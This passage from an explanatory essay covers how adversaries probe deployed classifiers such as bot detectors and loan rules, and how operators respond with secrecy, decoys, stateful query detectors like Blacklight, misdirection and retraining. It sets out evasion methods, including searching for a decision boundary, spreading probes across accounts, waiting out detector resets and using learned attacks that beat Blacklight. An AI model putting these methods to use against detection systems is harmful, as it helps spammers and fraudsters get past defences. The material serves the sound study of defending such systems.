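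An adversary can make up for some of the delay by sending more queries at once. Suppose the two-feature website closes a script's account only after a week. The ten-query search for the shortest pause that works would then take ten weeks. If the script's author instead registers nine scripts at a time with evenly spaced pauses, each round leaves a tenth of the candidates, and the search takes three weeks. But it requires 27 registrations, and the website rejects about half of them on average. At the invented prices of $0.01 per registration and $2 per rejection, the search costs about $27 instead of about $10. The delay makes the search slower and more expensive, but it also means the website hosts each fake account for a week, so it doesn't hinder a spammer who needs an account for only an hour.

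Facebook's engineers had reasons to react quickly. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe a system that checked activity on Facebook in real time to stop phishing, fraud and spam. They divide the contest between attacker and defender into a cycle of four phases. During "attack", nobody has noticed the attack yet. During "detect", the defender has noticed it but is still preparing a response. "Defense" and "mutate" follow, and then the attacker begins again with something new. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses*, a commentary on the paper, explains that the attacker controls the first two phases because the defender can't yet disrupt the attack.

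A deliberate delay prolongs the "detect" phase, in which the attack is still working. In slides from a talk, Stein (2011) calls latency "really important" and lists attackers who change their own patterns as a difference from ordinary machine learning. The cycle suggests that secrecy is better used to hide an immediate response. The "defense" phase, in which the defence is working, lasts until the attacker notices the response, so hiding the response prolongs that phase. This is an inference from the cycle, and Facebook has not published measurements of it.

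### Silence and decoys

An operator who acts silently tries to keep the adversary from telling what happened. Google advises website owners to act behind the scenes, but it offers no figures to show that this works better than blocking. Evidence from shadow banning suggests that silent action works mainly against people who don't check for it. An operator who also wants to fool people who do check ends up giving them some of what they wanted.

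A decoy gives the adversary false evidence of success. In March 2025, Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, introduced a tool called AI Labyrinth. It is meant for crawlers, programs that copy web pages, when they collect text for training AI models from websites that have asked them not to. Instead of blocking a crawler, the tool leads it through links to AI-written pages. Cloudflare said it chose this approach because an operator whose crawler is blocked learns that the website has noticed it and tries something else.

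The decoy also gives the defender feedback. Human visitors don't see the links, so a visitor who follows several in a row is almost certainly a program, and Cloudflare can use this to recognise it elsewhere. That benefit remains even if the crawler's operator soon discovers the trick. Cloudflare's announcement included no data on how long the decoys fool crawler operators. One way an operator could counter them is to discard pages unrelated to the rest of the website.

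Decoys use computing time, and any further harm they do depends on who receives them by mistake. Someone who is wrongly blocked at least knows that something is wrong, but a researcher whose harmless crawler ends up in a maze of irrelevant pages may not notice and may publish results based on them.

### The person who gets no explanation

When a site rejects a registration without saying so, honest visitors are less likely to notice than adversaries, who expect rejections and check for them. Someone who fills in a form honestly, sees "Thank you for registering" and then can't log in will probably suspect a typing error, and may register again in the same way. If their browser caused the rejection, switching to another might have solved the problem, but nobody tells them so. An adversary has the time and spare accounts to work this out, which an honest visitor usually lacks.

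Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects some of these people by requiring hosting services to give reasons for their restrictions. A service has to state the facts it relied on, say whether it used automated means, and explain how the user can contest the decision. It doesn't have to reveal a score or a threshold. The notice is due when the restriction begins, so a platform may wait before restricting a user but must notify them once it does.

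The duty applies only to content and accounts that a hosting service considers illegal or against its terms. In most cases, it doesn't seem to cover a shop that refuses an order or a form that discards a registration, and checkouts and registration forms are typical places for reCAPTCHA.

The exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content" depends on whether a post is spam, so a platform has to classify the post before it knows whether it owes the author an explanation. If its classifier mistakes a small shop's advertisements for spam, the platform will wrongly apply the exception and send no notice. This breaks the law, but the shop's owner is unlikely to find out. The exception also covers only commercial content, so someone who spreads a false rumour to influence an election is entitled to reasons, even though those reasons may help them avoid detection next time.

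An operator who wants to explain decisions to honest people without teaching adversaries can make the explanation take effort to get. For example, a bank could explain a refused payment only to a customer who comes to a branch with a passport. An adversary with a thousand fake accounts can't do that a thousand times, but honest customers also have to make the trip because of somebody else's mistake.

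### A secret rule is not a key

Operators usually keep the rule secret as well as the answers. Cryptographers have distrusted this practice since 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything about the system except the key. Designers of modern ciphers publish their methods and keep only the key private.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite the principle when they argue that researchers should test a classifier's defence against attackers who know how it works. The first version of AAA depended on attackers not knowing its method. It kept 73.4% of the pictures safe from an attacker who took the scores at face value, but 22.2% from one who knew when to do the opposite.

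But a classifier has no part that works like a key. A key is a random number that its owner can replace at any time, and a good cipher's output reveals nothing useful about it. A classifier's weights reflect differences between people and bots that an outsider can also observe, and each decision reveals a little more about the weights. The operator can't replace them by retraining as freely as a key's owner can replace the key. The operator can change the threshold freely, but an adversary can find the new one in about ten queries.

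This also doesn't mean that an operator should publish the classifier. Outsiders who study a published cipher may find its faults, but they still can't read anyone's messages. If the operator published the two-feature rule, whoever wrote the crude script would learn to wait half a second without having to use queries and lose a few accounts to find out. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues similarly consider defences that control a system's responses necessary but not sufficient. Secrecy forces an adversary to use queries and accounts to get information, and an operator who relies on it should assume that some adversaries will do so.

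### When hiding the rule hurts the one who hides it

So far secrecy has cost the honest users something and gained the operator a little. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that it can also make the operator's own decisions worse. Their main example is a bank that decides on loans, and their model makes these assumptions:

- The bank chooses a rule first, and the applicants then change their features to get approved.
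- Changing features costs something, and everybody knows how much. Applicants make the cheapest change that they think will succeed, if approval is worth the cost.
- The changes don't affect whether an applicant would really repay.
- If the rule is secret, applicants guess it from a sample of other people's features and results.
- The bank expects applicants to adapt, but designs its rule as if they knew it exactly.

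Suppose the applicants who will repay their loans are those with credit scores of at least 600, and applicants will raise their scores by up to 100 points to get approved, for example by opening another credit card. A bank that expects this sets its threshold at 700. If it publishes the threshold, everyone between 600 and 699 raises their score to 700 and gets a loan. Applicants below 600 would need more than 100 points, so the bank lends to everyone who will repay and no one else.

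If the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants guess 690, which is 10 points too low, those between 600 and 689 raise their scores only to 690. Those between 690 and 699 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank refuses everyone between 600 and 699, although all of them would have repaid. Guessing 10 points too high does less damage. If applicants guess 710, only those between 600 and 609 give up, because they think they can't get approved.

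Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the bank's error rate the "price of opacity". Let *E* be the share of applicants who get a different result when the rule is secret, and let *e* be the bank's error rate when the rule is public. Secrecy can correct at most the errors that the bank would have made anyway, so it corrects at most *e*. All other changes in *E* are new errors. The price is therefore at least

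(*E* − *e*) − *e* = *E* − 2*e*

and it is positive whenever *E* is more than twice *e*. They also prove that everyone in *E* would have been approved under the public rule and is refused under the secret one.

Secrecy hurts a bank that has already raised its threshold to allow for gaming, but it can help one that hasn't. If the bank had naively set its threshold at 600, publishing it would let applicants with 500 points raise their scores and get loans they won't repay. If the threshold were secret and those applicants guessed 590, they would fall short and the bank would avoid the bad loans.

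Ghalme and colleagues estimated how much secrecy reduces a lender's accuracy, using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another, and simulating how applicants would change six features. When applicants had few examples to learn from, keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the loss was still about 4 points. When examples were scarce, the secret rule refused about half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved. However, these results depend on simulated behaviour, and the study judged creditworthiness by Prosper's own risk score rather than by whether people had repaid a loan.

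The burden also depended on whom an applicant knew. The researchers used Prosper's social network to decide whose results each applicant could see. One applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion from their results, changed her features and was refused. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) mentions related work in which groups with access to different examples end up with unfairly different results.

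*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models an institution that keeps changing its rule. Applicants arrive one after another and don't know the current rule, but they know all the earlier ones and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the next newer one. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the institution's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is the largest number of different applicants who can make themselves look the same. These are worst-case results for institutions that don't randomise, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes. They also assume that the institution later learns the truth about every applicant, whereas a real bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

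Ghalme and colleagues attribute the problem to the bank not knowing what applicants believe about its rule. When the bank hides the rule, it can no longer predict how applicants will behave. If it could predict their guesses, it could choose a rule that allowed for them, and the usual guarantees would hold again.

Bot detection differs from lending because no script should get in. If a secret rule leads a script's author to choose too short a pause, the website loses nothing. The result matters for honest visitors whom the classifier misjudges and who would change something if they knew what. When someone with an unusual browser abandons a checkout page that keeps refusing them, the shop loses a sale that a short explanation could have saved.

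## Recognising a series of probes and changing the rule

Near the end of the halving search, the script's author sent five registrations in a row with pauses of 704, 696, 700, 698 and 699 milliseconds, all with a mouse speed of 2,000 pixels per second. Any one of them could have come from a person, but five people in a row are unlikely to behave so similarly. An operator who compared each registration with earlier ones might notice the similarity. Researchers call this stateful detection, because the defence keeps a record, or state, of past queries.

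The resemblance is more suspicious when the registrations share more features. Suppose 100,000 people register every day, one in 100 moves the mouse at about the same speed as the script, and one in 100 pauses for about as long. If the two features are unrelated, about ten honest people a day resemble the script in both, so five similar registrations prove little. With a third unrelated feature that is equally rare, such a person would register about once in ten days, and with a fourth, about once in a thousand days. Researchers have mostly tested stateful detection on pictures, which have thousands of features.

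### One history per account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced the first stateful defence against attacks of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network reduces each picture to 256 numbers, and the detector stores only these. The researchers trained the network to give nearly the same numbers to a picture and to a slightly rotated or brightened copy of it.

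When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order.

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries on average to disguise a picture, and set off 288 alarms. That is one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for this detector, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The attack still succeeded every time, but the adversary would have used up almost 300 accounts on one picture.

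Chen and colleagues also tested adversaries who know about the detector and alter each query so that it looks different from the others but should still get the same answer. The most successful version needed 97 accounts. Another approach, which partly relied on a substitute model, needed 82 accounts but succeeded on only 14% of the pictures.

How much this deters an adversary depends on how hard or expensive it is to open a new account. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something such as a phone number or a valid credit card. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) object that attackers often control many accounts and can switch to another after a ban, keeping everything they have learned. In their example, an attacker sends 328 queries, the detector flags six, and the model answers the other 322. An attacker can also leave each account before it has sent 50 queries,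 so the detector never has enough queries to compare.

The operator could put everyone's queries into a single history, but the comparisons would take too long. Li and colleagues found that with a million small pictures in the history, checking a new one took 240 times as long as classifying it.

### Fingerprints for every query

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues propose instead, ignores accounts and compares each query with all recent ones. To make this fast, it stores a short fingerprint of each picture. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) explain the procedure in the first version of the paper:

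1. Blacklight rounds the picture's colour values to a coarse scale, which removes very small changes, and lines them up in one long row.
2. It slides a window of 20 values along the row, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping pieces.
3. It turns each piece into a hash, a random-looking number that is always the same for the same piece but doesn't reveal what the piece contained. The calculation includes a secret number, so outsiders can't reproduce it.
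4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the first 50 as the fingerprint.
5. If more than 25 of the 50 also occur in the fingerprint of any earlier query, it flags the new one.

Changing one colour value changes at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes and, on average, removes less than one hash from the fingerprint. Two unrelated photographs share hardly any hashes.

In the 2022 tests, Blacklight detected seven of the eight attacks within two to nine queries, and the eighth, the Boundary Attack, within 50 on average. It rejects each query it flags but leaves the account open, so an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm. None of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker continued after rejections. The 2020 version of the paper compared Blacklight with the older detector on CIFAR-10, against attackers who switch accounts.

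| Attack | Queries flagged by the 2019 detector | By Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded against the 2019 detector | Against Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

Blacklight has to empty its memory periodically, for example once a day, so an attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. In the 2020 tests, HopSkipJump needed 1,092 resets to succeed this way. With daily resets, the attacker would make roughly one useful query a day and need about three years.

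The false-alarm rate was below 0.1% in the 2020 version. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process 300 million pictures a day, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 300,000 false alarms a day. The rate on a social network would probably be higher than in the tests, because many people there post the same picture, while the test collections contain few near-duplicates. Someone who corrects a typing error and resubmits a form also sends two nearly identical inputs.

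A stricter definition of "similar" reduces false alarms but lets more probes through. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) say that designers usually choose the balance by trial and error, and they derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of such detectors.

Both detectors also rely on the adversary wanting a small change to one particular input. When Li and colleagues allowed HopSkipJump three times the usual change, Blacklight detected only 55% of the attacks, and at four times it detected 40%. An adversary who will accept any misclassified picture doesn't need a series of similar queries. Chen and colleagues point out that their CIFAR-10 model was right 92% of the time, so submitting unrelated pictures would produce an error after about 13 tries.

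### An alarm is also a decision

A probe detector is itself a deployed classifier that sorts queries into probes and honest ones. An adversary whose query is rejected learns that the detector classed it as a probe. The adversary can then make the next query less similar to the earlier ones and see whether the model answers it. This is the same kind of search as the one for the shortest pause, but for the detector's boundary.

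Chen and colleagues had already calculated how much an adversary can learn about their detector from a closed account. To find out which queries the detector treats as similar, an adversary can send 50 queries and then watch which later query gets the account closed. This reveals at most about 5.6 bits per account. They thought that an attack on the detector would take thousands of accounts, and that closing accounts after a delay would reveal even less.

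Blacklight returns a decision on every query, so an adversary can learn from it much faster. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues used its rejections to adapt existing attacks until the attacks evaded it.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues later repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with up to 5,000 queries per picture, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the altered picture within a fixed distance of the original. Against Blacklight, ordinary HopSkipJump succeeded in 15% of cases and Feng and colleagues' version in 50%. The adaptation made almost no difference to BAGS, a faster relative of the Boundary Attack, which succeeded in 0% of cases without it and 1% with it.

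In this test, a rejection looked like any other unfavourable answer, so the adapted attack lacked the clear signal it was designed to use. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then let a reinforcement learning program adjust the attacks based on the answers they received. Its versions of HopSkipJump and BAGS succeeded in 78% and 98% of cases, respectively. Hiding rejections therefore isn't enough to protect a detector whose rule stays fixed.

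### Why a truthful model can't rely on better training

*The Adaptive Arms Race*, which reports these tests, also argues that training a more robust model isn't enough to stop decision-based attacks. HopSkipJump relies on the model's decisions at every stage. If those decisions are true, a theorem guarantees that the attack settles at a boundary point from which no small change brings it closer to the input the attacker wants. Adversarial training moves the boundary, but the attacker still receives true decisions about the new one.

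The model must therefore sometimes return something other than its actual decision, but only to the adversary. An honest user might submit exactly the same input and should get a true answer. A classifier that uses only the input cannot distinguish the two, so it also needs context, such as earlier queries.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem proves only that the attack reaches the boundary, not that the boundary is close to the original input. If training moves the boundary far enough away, the attack ends with a change too large to count as a success. The paper's results include such cases. Adversarial training alone reduced HopSkipJump's success rate within 5,000 queries from 73% to 30% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, although the rate stayed at 100% on CIFAR-10.

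### False answers for suspected probes

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a defence that misdirects attackers by answering suspected probes with the second most likely label. Like the 2019 detector, it uses a neural network that places similar pictures close together. It stores the position of the last query it flagged as a probe and draws a sphere around it. If a new query falls inside the sphere, the defence gives the false label and centres the sphere on the new query.

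The simple version uses a fixed radius for the sphere, while in the adaptive version a reinforcement learning program chooses the radius for each query. The program is rewarded for catching probes and penalised for misleading honest users. Its only input is the content of the queries. In the main tests, about half of the queries were honest.

The table shows results for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. The figures under the query budgets are average distances between the altered picture and the original, so larger is better for the defender. The two pictures start 20 units apart, and an attack succeeds if it reduces the distance to below 3.

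| Attack | Defence | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 3.42 | 1.43 | 0.41 | 100% |
| Ordinary | Fixed radius | 11.14 | 10.81 | 10.33 | 7% |
| Adaptive | Fixed radius | 5.68 | 3.61 | 2.12 | 85% |
| Ordinary | Adaptive | 17.17 | 16.35 | 15.56 | 0% |
| Adaptive | Trained, then frozen | 13.19 | 11.82 | 10.69 | 2% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive (best case for the attack) | 10.30 | 9.04 | 7.55 | 23% |
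| Adaptive | Adaptive (best case for the defence) | 14.46 | 13.93 | 13.08 | 1% |

Without a defence, going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries brings the altered picture almost 90% closer to the original. With the fixed radius, the same increase brings the ordinary attack's picture only 7% closer, because false answers misdirect the attack. But an attack that learns from the answers gets past the fixed radius in 85% of cases, although the defence would have looked almost perfect if tested only against ordinary attacks.

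Freezing the defence after training carries a similar risk. The frozen defence worked well against the adaptive HopSkipJump, but the adaptive BAGS beat it in 30% of cases. When both sides kept learning, BAGS succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time, and HopSkipJump between 1% and 23%. On MNIST, HopSkipJump reached 36% in its best case. The researchers trained each side in turn against the other's best strategy so far, and the success rate rose and fell before levelling off.

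In the main tests, the defence barely affected honest users. The model classified 91.7% of their pictures correctly without it and at least 91.4% with it, while adversarial training lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. When nobody was attacking, accuracy with the defence fell to between 90.5% and 91.0%, because it had been trained for conditions in which half the queries were probes. Misled users get a wrong answer that looks like any other answer. If one query in 1,000 belonged to an attack and the defence misled 1% of honest users, it would mislead about ten of them for every probe it received. The paper suggests retraining the defence for the actual share of attacks, but an operator would first have to know that share.

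All of these tests used small images and ran one attack at a time, with each attack aiming for a particular label. A defence that follows the last probe it recognised could lose track if two attackers took turns, although Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think they could extend it to handle several attackers. They name bot detection as a subject for future work.

Misdirection is harder on a website that can only accept or reject, because the second most likely answer for a rejected script is to accept it. The website can safely mislead an adversary only by rejecting probes that should pass. Suppose it recognises the author's search for the shortest pause after four queries and rejects everything that follows. The author will then conclude that the script has to wait 750 milliseconds instead of 700, but after the second query the author already had a pause that worked.

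The detector may be more useful once the adversary has finished probing. A script that registers hundreds of accounts with the same pause and mouse speed also produces a series of similar inputs. To avoid standing out, the adversary has to vary the script's behaviour while keeping it on the accepted side of the boundary.

### Moving the boundary

An operator can also change the rule after an adversary finishes searching. If retraining moves the shortest pause that works from 700 to 740 milliseconds, the ten answers that led the adversary to 700 are out of date, and the script stops working. A change in the middle of a search disrupts it more, because the adversary then combines answers about two different boundaries. Neither change affects a script that waits for a full second.

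An adversary who keeps probing doesn't have to start over, because the new boundary will probably lie near the old one. If the adversary knows that the new shortest pause is within about 64 milliseconds of the old one, there are roughly 128 candidates, and seven queries are enough to find it. Three queries narrow it to a 16-millisecond range, which is close enough for most purposes. The operator has to check every new version for faults, and each change will block some honest visitors who were previously let in.

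Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, treat retraining as a way to recover after an attack has succeeded, and warn that it can conflict with measures that make the first success harder. Suppose the two-feature website accepted only visitors who behave almost exactly like the average person. A script would need many more queries to get in, but once it did, the operator could not tell its behaviour from a person's and so would have nothing to retrain on.

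They propose using fewer features in the deployed model to hide some of what distinguishes legitimate inputs. For example, an operator might leave typing rhythm out of the rule but keep recording it. Scripts would get in more easily at first, but the people writing them would get no feedback about typing and have no reason to imitate it. The operator could then use typing rhythm to find the scripts and train the next model. The old answers really would be of little use against that model, because they contain no information about typing rhythm.

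An operator can train several models and pick one at random for each query instead of replacing the model. One method that Sethi and colleagues review divides the features among the models, so an adversary never knows which features the classifier will use for a given query. Earlier researchers had found that a uniformly random choice gives the best protection against an adversary who reacts to it.

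But the website has to accept honest people no matter which model it picks, so the models must agree about most people, and an adversary can aim for inputs that all the models accept. Suppose the website switches at random between a rule that requires a pause of at least 500 milliseconds and one that requires at least 700. A script that pauses for 600 milliseconds gets in on about half its attempts, and one that pauses for 700 always gets in. The adversary can discover this by sending each version a few times. Sethi and colleagues conclude that randomly chosen models, like restrictive ones, leak so much information that an adversary can eventually make attacks look just like legitimate inputs.

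Changing the rule every day can make stateful detection more effective, because the adversary has to send a new series of probes each day to find the boundary again. But the series may be short, and three registrations a day are far too few for the 2019 detector, which needs 50 from one account. Blacklight can flag a query that resembles a single earlier one, but on a website that measures only a few features, a detector that did this would also flag many honest visitors.
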